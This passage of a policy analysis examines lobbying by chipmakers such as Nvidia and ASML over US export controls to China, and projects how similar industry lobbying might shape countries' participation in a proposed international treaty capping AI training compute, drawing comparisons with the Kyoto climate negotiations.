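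The reversal brought Nvidia almost no money. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that August, Nvidia said that some Chinese customers had received licences but that it had shipped nothing under them. It told investors that the H20 brought in about $50 million in the quarter to October, less than 0.1 percent of its revenue. Chinese officials had been discouraging companies from buying the chip. Even if Nvidia's lobbying changed the American position, it could not make the Chinese government accept the chips.

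In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20 on the Commerce Department's measure, and that the United States would receive 25 percent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. For every two H200s a company shipped to American customers, it could send at most one to China or Macau. It also had to certify that the exports would not delay any American order, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

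Huang had asked for this kind of access, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, agreed with him. But Trump also wanted the money and a trade truce with China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump later suggested his commerce secretary might have held back restrictions on one of Nvidia's customers to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. That concern would give him a reason to allow some chip sales even without lobbying from Nvidia.

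### Congress and the remote-access rule

The best evidence of Nvidia's influence concerns the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China. Its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill in 2025. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support, and congressional leaders left it out, as Eastland recounts in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop him, though that sum probably includes lobbying on other subjects. Because the White House also opposed the act, even this case does not show what Nvidia could have done alone.

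Nvidia had less success in committee. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block chip export licences, although Sacks had attacked it (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, compared the chips to weapons. Republicans who accepted industry's arguments about ordinary AI rules were evidently less willing to accept them on chip exports to China.

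Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities were investigating over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Officials reportedly suspected her of spying for Beijing, which rejected the claim, and Megaspeed denied diverting chips. Huang returned 11 days later, but House Speaker Mike Johnson had already said that Congress increasingly favoured new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. Democrats had also just won the House, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the restrictions, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported.

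By December the leaders of both houses had agreed to put three bills into the defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or check where they are. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

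The administration acted on another loophole without waiting for Congress. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in foreign data centres. A rule of 16 November requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 750 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad, if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. The rule therefore regulates how companies use chips as well as where they ship them.

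The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reported that Nvidia had lobbied against this rule. The department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A lobby on good terms with one part of a government can still lose when another part takes over the decision.

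### What the cost claims left out

#### Lost Chinese sales

China provided 17 percent of Nvidia's revenue, Fortune reported in January 2025, so the company had a lot to lose from export controls. Its revenue nevertheless more than doubled, from $46.7 billion in the quarter ending in July 2025 to $96.2 billion in the same quarter a year later. In its 2026 forecasts, Nvidia assumed that it would sell no data-centre processors to China. In one such forecast, in February, it projected revenue of $78.0 billion for the next quarter, and it took in $81.6 billion.

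The controls may still have cost Nvidia revenue. As with Charles River Associates' estimates of GDP losses, the loss should be measured against what would have happened otherwise. If Nvidia had earned another 17 percent of its revenue from China on top of its sales elsewhere, it would have taken in almost $20 billion more in the quarter to July 2026. That figure probably overstates the loss, because Nvidia could not make enough chips for the customers it already had. Huang said in the company's November 2025 results that "cloud GPUs are sold out", so a chip for China would often have meant one fewer for another customer. The loss would become more serious if demand elsewhere weakened.

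The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, also said that mandatory chip tracking could be costly, and Eastland reports that Nvidia and others in an industry group had called it untested and possibly infeasible. Then, in the week of Huang's hearings in December 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to track its chips with Nvidia software. Some kind of tracking was clearly feasible, though tracking through software that cooperative customers install may be much easier than tracking that a smuggler cannot disable. Nvidia also signalled that it might support limits on exports to American adversaries when Congress seemed likely to impose them anyway, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

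#### Lost leadership

Nvidia's statement on the AI Diffusion Rule did not estimate how much leadership the United States would lose, or by when. *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), from the think tank Brookings rather than a chipmaker, made a similar case. It argued that the limits on about 150 countries would reduce demand for American chips and encourage those countries to build on other suppliers' technology.

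This depends on whether another supplier has chips to sell. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year and would probably sell nearly all of them in China. He was defending his own policy, but he also warned that China was catching up quickly. Nobody can test the prediction about the 150 countries, because the administration never enforced the rule.

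#### Faster Chinese substitutes

The claim that controls speed up Chinese substitutes is the strongest of the three. When Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei gains customers who would have preferred Nvidia and uses their money to improve its next chip. Chinese programmers also start writing software for Huawei's chips, which makes it harder for Nvidia to win them back. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The Chinese government's resistance to the H20 also supports him, since the government seemed willing to give up some computing power in the short term to build up its own industry.

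Evidence also suggests that substitutes can arrive earlier than officials expect. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without EUV machines. In May 2025, on the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, which suggests there was some demand for them.

But China was already trying to replace foreign chips, and had set up a national fund for this in 2014, so the controls probably strengthened an existing policy. Chinese companies still went to great trouble to get Nvidia's chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. These companies would have less reason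 to rent chips abroad if Huawei could supply enough good ones.

A ban on selling chips to China gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while a ban on selling chipmaking machines makes it harder for them to serve those customers. The argument that controls encourage Chinese substitutes is therefore much stronger against chip bans than against machine bans. It is a prediction about the next decade, so Nvidia's good results in 2026 do not refute it.

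Substitution resembles carbon leakage, but ABARE at least estimated how large leakage would be. Nvidia's 2025 statement gives no estimate for substitution. Without one, a government cannot tell whether an export control will slow China slightly less than hoped or fail altogether.

### How the Dutch government protected ASML

The Netherlands gave the United States much of what it wanted, but slowly and within narrow limits. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to sell an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China lapse. ASML kept selling China older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. In October 2022, Washington barred American companies from selling China their best chipmaking tools, and it wanted the Dutch to do the same.

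In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that ASML would also need licences to export its more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. She cited national security and did not name China. ASML could still sell the other models, and Chinese factories hurried to buy them. In 2024 China provided more than a third of ASML's sales. According to Eastland, ASML expected that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026, so the controls and the end of the rush have reduced China's share without ending sales there.

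The Dutch government also wanted to make these decisions itself. The United States had claimed control over two older ASML machines because they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own licences for them, so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington. That December the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American control over equipment made abroad. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which already had controls of their own, so partial compliance had given the Dutch some protection from stricter rules.

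In March 2024, after ASML suggested that it might expand abroad, the Dutch government announced €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and electricity in the region around the company's headquarters. ASML's complaints were mainly about room to grow and access to foreign workers, not exports, but a government that spends that much to keep one company will listen to it about exports too.

The Match Act would put this compromise at risk. The administration would negotiate with allies for a period, then apply American controls to their companies. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing some machines already in China. Under the version that congressional leaders accepted, ASML would need American permission to service them. Eastland calls this a small win for equipment makers but does not say who obtained it.

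### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's main concern was its companies' factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix has large plants in Wuxi and Dalian, all of which need American equipment. The South Korean government asked for exemptions from the October 2022 controls rather than campaigning against them. It obtained a one-year exemption, then open-ended permission in October 2023. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would end that permission, and later replaced it with yearly approvals, which let the companies keep operating but allowed Washington to reconsider each year.

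Samsung's and SK Hynix's interests differed. When the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, Samsung had more to lose, because SK Hynix was selling most of its high-bandwidth memory to Nvidia. If the South Korean government had asked the two companies what they wanted, they might have given different answers.

Taiwan was even less able to refuse, because it depends on American weapons to deter China. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 after the United States changed its rules, and in late 2024 it stopped making some advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out how foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, should check what they were making and who it was for. The Commerce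 Department said the public had asked for more such procedures, so at least some of those affected apparently preferred detailed rules to uncertainty. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export blacklist in June 2025.

### How far they resemble Australia

Like Australia before Kyoto, the countries that host chipmakers export something that other countries would buy less of under a treaty. South Korea, for example, could exempt its own AI developers from a limit and still lose orders for memory chips if Nvidia sold fewer processors. Chips make up about a fifth of South Korea's exports, so its government would be aware of this risk even without lobbying.

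These companies would probably resist a general limit harder than they resisted the export controls. Under the controls, Nvidia could sell the chips that China did not get to other customers, and ASML could sell China older machines. A limit on every buyer would leave no unrestricted customers, though companies could still sell some chips for running existing models or for other work.

Chip exporters also have more power over a treaty than Australia did. If Australia had stopped exporting coal, Indonesia or South Africa could have sold more. Nobody can replace ASML's EUV machines for now, so a limit would be much easier to enforce with Dutch participation and would have a large gap without it.

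They are also less free to use that power. Howard could refuse to ratify Kyoto because the United States had rejected it first. But the United States has been pushing its allies to restrict chip sales, and it can punish them if they refuse. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have mostly bargained over exemptions and timing. If Washington rejected a treaty on AI limits, their governments would be much closer to Howard's position in 2002.

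## What such lobbying could do to participation in AI limits

No treaty limits the most capable AI systems, so nobody has yet seen companies lobby for or against one. The best guides to what they might do are the climate record and AI companies' behaviour over other AI rules. Inferences from these are projections, and coal and AI differ in some large ways.

### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Its researchers drafted a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would at first be the only members of its governing council. They hope that nearly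 every other country would then join the coalition.

The parties would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but could do smaller ones freely. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The parties would also restrict research into better training methods, because such research lets developers build equally capable models with less computing power. People could keep using existing models.

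The cap is a tenth of the threshold for the strictest tier of the EU's AI Act, and the EU still allows developers to train models above that threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly four times the cap. The draft would therefore stop every leading developer from training a successor to its main product, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding limits later.

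Countries lost very little by staying out of Kyoto, but staying out of this treaty would cut them off from AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Montreal Protocol used a milder version of this threat by restricting trade in CFCs with countries outside it. In Putnam's terms, the threat of losing access to chips widens most countries' win-sets because it makes having no deal worse for them. It would work badly on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

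### Whose refusal would stop a treaty

A treaty on AI could copy Kyoto's 55 percent threshold for entry into force and count AI compute instead of emissions. The United States had about 36 percent of the emissions that counted for Kyoto, so the other countries could still reach 55 percent without it if Russia joined. They would not come close under the AI treaty, because the United States has a much larger share of AI compute.

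According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's May 2025 measurements of the performance of large chip clusters show the same pattern, as do the shares that Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects for 2031.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | Total without the United States |
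|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | 28% |
| Clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | about 25% |
| Projection for 2031 | about 69% | about 15% | about 16% | about 31% |

Under a 55 percent threshold, a state can block the treaty alone if it holds more than 45 percent of whatever the treaty counts. Only the United States holds that much. If China refused to join, the other countries would still hold about 90 percent, so the treaty could take effect without it.

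The Chinese figure is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and its median estimate would be about a third of all Chinese compute. This uncertainty does not threaten the American veto, because the American share would fall below 45 percent only if China had about seven times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates.

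A government would also have to decide what to count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a system's location does not show who uses it, because customers can rent it from abroad. But counting by owner would not help the other countries. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025.

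A compute threshold would give very little weight to the states that host chipmakers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations and cannot normally join its treaties. The drafters could instead name the states whose ratification they need. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. Naming a state gives it a veto over the treaty's entry into force, which gives its industries a reason to lobby over whether it ratifies.

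### Three ways the industry could act

#### United opposition

If developers, cloud companies and chipmakers all opposed a cap, they would have an advantage before the talks began, because they have most of the information officials would want when writing the negotiators' instructions. Officials would want to know how many planned training runs a cap would stop, what inspectors could check without learning trade secrets, and how much the cap and inspections would cost.

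US negotiators would probably be instructed to reject any cap unless China accepts the same cap, with the same inspections, at the same time. This resembles the Byrd–Hagel condition on developing countries. The demand is also sensible, so readers could not tell from the wording alone whether a company had suggested it.

If governments wanted a treaty despite this opposition, the most likely terms would be voluntary pledges, or a cap too high to affect any model that a company planned to train. The Global Climate Coalition (GCC) urged the Senate to approve the UNFCCC on similar terms in 1992. A strict treaty would face opposition from 34 senators, enough to block it, and a president might never submit it. Joining without a Senate vote would be harder than it was for Obama with the Paris Agreement, because he relied on a convention that the Senate had already approved, and AI has no equivalent.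 A president who found another way to join would still need Congress to pass a law enforcing the cap, and 41 senators could block that law. The next president could also withdraw from the treaty.

AI companies have fewer natural allies in Congress than coal companies had. They employ few union members, so unlike coal companies they cannot count on trade unions to make their case to Democrats, and public opinion was turning against them by the 2026 elections. But Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, so many legislators have some in their states, and many voters have savings in technology shares. A united industry would probably do better by persuading the president than by campaigning in public.

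It might not take much persuasion to keep the United States out of international limits on AI. President Trump has said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) As with Kyoto, lobbying might mostly make a likely refusal nearly certain.

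#### A split industry

This is closer to the situation in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a slower pace, Meta did not see the need, and Nvidia was fighting limits on its sales. Officials would hear competing estimates, and Bernhagen's evidence suggests that business should then have less influence.

The instructions might then allow a cap, and the companies would argue about its level. A leading developer could accept a cap near the size of the models it had already trained. A company still catching up would want a much higher cap or none, and chipmakers would prefer rules on training runs to rules on how many chips a customer can own. An easy compromise would be a cap high enough for all of them that governments promise to lower later, but it would limit very little at first.

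A split among companies helps less with ratification, because supporters need about twice as many senators to approve a treaty as opponents need to block it. Companies that had already adapted to a treaty might argue against leaving it. But Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement even though ExxonMobil had asked him to stay in.

The split among AI companies may also depend on how vague the proposals are. A company can call for a slower pace without committing to a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would stop OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Meta. A text with such a cap could reunite the industry in opposition, while one about outside evaluators and incident reports probably would not.

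#### Support in return for exemptions

Canada's oil producers could not stop ratification in 2002, but they got a limit on what they would have to pay. AI companies could offer to support a treaty in return for a higher cap or exemptions for military projects, models already in training, or research.

Their government would then make the exemption a condition of signing. Senators would have less reason to vote against a treaty that the affected companies accepted, so the United States would be more likely to join than in either of the other cases. The treaty would also do less, and how much less would depend on which exemption the companies won.

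Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as training methods improve. At that rate, raising the cap tenfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ calculations, would have the same effect as about two years of progress. If governments kept the lower cap but left research alone, then after five years a training run at the cap could do what would now take 243 times as much computing power. Exempting research would therefore weaken the treaty far more than raising the cap, even though the exemption sounds more modest and many scientists would support it on principle.

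Companies with generous exemptions would have little reason to press for withdrawal. But Canada left Kyoto after weak domestic rules had let its emissions grow until compliance became expensive. If AI companies keep building data centres for permitted uses, a country could leave an agreement and begin a huge training run soon afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their draft, which lets countries keep their chips. They think if governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

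### Putting a price on a pause

Trump has already made a kind of cost claim. He told Fox News in November 2026 that he was open to "reasonable" AI rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). "Value" could mean share prices or national output, and the trillions could be lost over one year or twenty.

An economist who wanted a more official-looking number could use the method that Charles River Associates (CRA) used for the oil industry. Consider an invented economy that produces $30 trillion a year and would grow by 2 percent a year without AI and 3 percent with it. If a five-year pause removed all of AI's contribution, total output over those five years would be $4.8 trillion lower.

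The estimated cost of a pause depends heavily on the forecast of growth without one. If AI would have raised growth to 5 percent instead of 3, the same pause costs $14.8 trillion. A high forecast is easy to justify from recent data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply it almost a hundredfold. But Epoch AI points out that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up chip production much further would require dramatic economic changes. A forecast that extends the trend may therefore overstate the cost of a pause by including growth that would not have happened even without one.

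CRA also assumed that clean energy would always be far too expensive to help much. A similar assumption for AI would be that the economy gains nothing more from it once developers stop training larger models. Under the draft treaty, businesses could keep finding uses for existing models and building specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars. If this work made up half of the lost growth in the first example, the cost would fall from $4.8 trillion to $2.4 trillion.

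Finally, CRA's method left out the harm that a policy prevents. The pause costs $2.4 trillion, so it breaks even if it lowers the chance of a $240 trillion disaster (eight years of this economy's output) by one percentage point. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. Anyone who agrees will find the pause cheap, while someone who thinks the chance is close to zero will find it absurdly expensive. Nobody can measure this probability, so a study's sponsor could leave it out and sound cautious.

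In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. His results depend heavily on how much people value extra income when they are already rich, and on whether AI would help them live longer. A figure for lost output alone doesn't account for either factor.

### Whether a limit without China would be useless

The objection that a treaty is pointless unless every large country joins is stronger for AI than for carbon. Europe reduces warming a little with each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids emitting, whatever China does. But if the danger is that anyone builds an AI that people cannot control, one developer outside the treaty could undo the whole benefit.

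Scher and colleagues accept most of this. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. But their proposed treaty includes China as a founding member, so the objection to an American pause doesn't apply to it.

"Useless" is too strong a word even for an American pause. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese developers could keep training during the pause, but with much less hardware if Washington also kept American chips from them. It is unclear how much this would slow them, since they have stayed within months of the American companies despite having about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

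#### The dialogue since September 2026

Whether China would accept a limit is partly an empirical question, and the two governments have begun to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that Washington wrote "super intelligence" and Beijing wrote "AI". The dialogue was part of an eight-point package that also covered tariffs, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

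Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither exchange would limit what a company can train.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some minimal safeguards would be good. When an interviewer asked what these were, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Bessent announced a more specific result, that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. But VOA found no mention of this in the written statements from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and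 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its chip controls again, and China threatened countermeasures. The Chinese account of the meeting still promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on.

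These talks show that China will discuss the risks of AI with the United States while the two compete over chips. They don't show whether China would accept a cap, because there is no sign that either side has proposed one. Trump's officials are not seeking one, and Bessent said after the summit that the United States "must stay ahead".

An industry that opposed a treaty could therefore keep demanding Chinese participation at little risk, as the GCC did with developing countries in 1997. The risk is somewhat greater with AI, because developing countries had the Berlin Mandate's exemption to defend and China has no comparable exemption. If China offered to accept inspections, opponents would lose their best argument.

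### Where the comparison with fossil fuels may fail

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, compares the way large technology companies fund university research to the tobacco industry's use of academics. The comparison also fits CRA and ABARE, the Australian agency that sold seats on its modelling committee. But technology companies also fund computer science because they need it, and AI has large benefits, which cigarettes do not. Funding alone also does not show that a researcher changed a conclusion.

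Some differences between AI and fossil fuels make lobbying more dangerous, and others make it less so. The simplest difference is the number of companies, which has both effects. The GCC had dozens of members and struggled to raise money once most of them saw no further need to pay. Five companies own most AI compute, so each has enough at stake to pay for a campaign alone. Olson would have called this a privileged group. But governments would also have fewer companies to watch and bargain with.

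AI developers will find it harder to use the GCC's first argument, that the science is too uncertain, because their opponents can quote the developers' own leaders. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong". In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, although Meta had been the least keen on slowing down. Representative Yassamin Ansari quickly used his essay to call for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. The GCC's scientists, by contrast, put their doubts about the uncertainty argument in a draft that stayed hidden for years. A company can still admit the danger but argue that any particular treaty would increase it by letting a less careful country get ahead.

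The most important difference between AI and fossil fuels is probably military value. Governments want advanced AI for weapons, intelligence and cyber defence, whereas no army needed coal companies to keep emitting. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the American military, announced a command for autonomous warfare. A government might therefore refuse a cap on AI for military reasons even if every company wanted one. Treating that refusal as proof of lobbying would repeat a mistake that is easy to make about coal in the climate record.

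Chipmakers would lose less from a cap on training than coal companies would from the end of coal. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Under the draft treaty, chips could still run existing models in monitored buildings. But some of the demand for these chips depends on customers expecting better models every year, and it might shrink if models stopped improving. Nvidia might accept limits on training and still oppose inspections of its customers.

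Finally, some companies could gain from a cap. If existing models stayed on sale and nobody could train better ones, the companies that were ahead when the treaty took effect would stay ahead. That gives leading developers a reason to support a treaty, but also a reason to delay it until their next model is ready. DuPont had a similar reason to support a global limit on CFCs in the 1980s, because the limit would bind its competitors too.

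### Remedies

Making companies disclose what they fund is easy, but the climate evidence suggests it has little effect. A rule for studies of AI policy would have to cover advertisements and speeches as well as the studies themselves, because it was the advertisements and speeches that left out CRA's sponsor. Even that might change little. Critics had publicised who paid for ABARE's modelling by August 1997, and Australian ministers still relied on it at Kyoto.

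Independent modelling has a better record, though not because it produces lower figures. The Energy Information Administration's comparison of Kyoto forecasts was useful because it showed which assumptions made the forecasts differ, but it came a year after the Byrd–Hagel vote. For AI, a government could ask several groups to model the same pause before negotiations start, and to publish results with and without the harm the pause might prevent. Somebody would have to fund the estimates of that harm in advance, or they might be left unfinished, like ABARE's model of climate damage.

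ABARE could have balanced its advisory body by waiving the Australian Conservation Foundation's fee. Finding independent members for an AI committee would be harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the most advanced research, and many of them work for AI companies. A government can instead keep lobbyists out of the drafting. Doing so helped Julia Gillard pass Australia's carbon price in 2011, but it did not stop the next government from repealing the law.

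Compensation is the most expensive remedy and may be the most useful, but it does not guarantee success. Free allowances won over some companies in 2009, yet the American cap-and-trade bill still failed. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Replacing all of it at the 2025 price would cost about $530 billion, roughly half of what the industry spends on infrastructure in a year. Governments would not need to buy most of these chips, because their owners could still use them for permitted work, but few voters would want to pay Amazon or Microsoft for the rest.

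A smaller sum might achieve more in the countries that make the chips. A cap would reduce exports from South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, and a compute threshold would give them little say. Guaranteed orders for chips that customers could still legally use would help their governments answer complaints from their largest companies. Dutch government spending on the region around ASML is a loose precedent.
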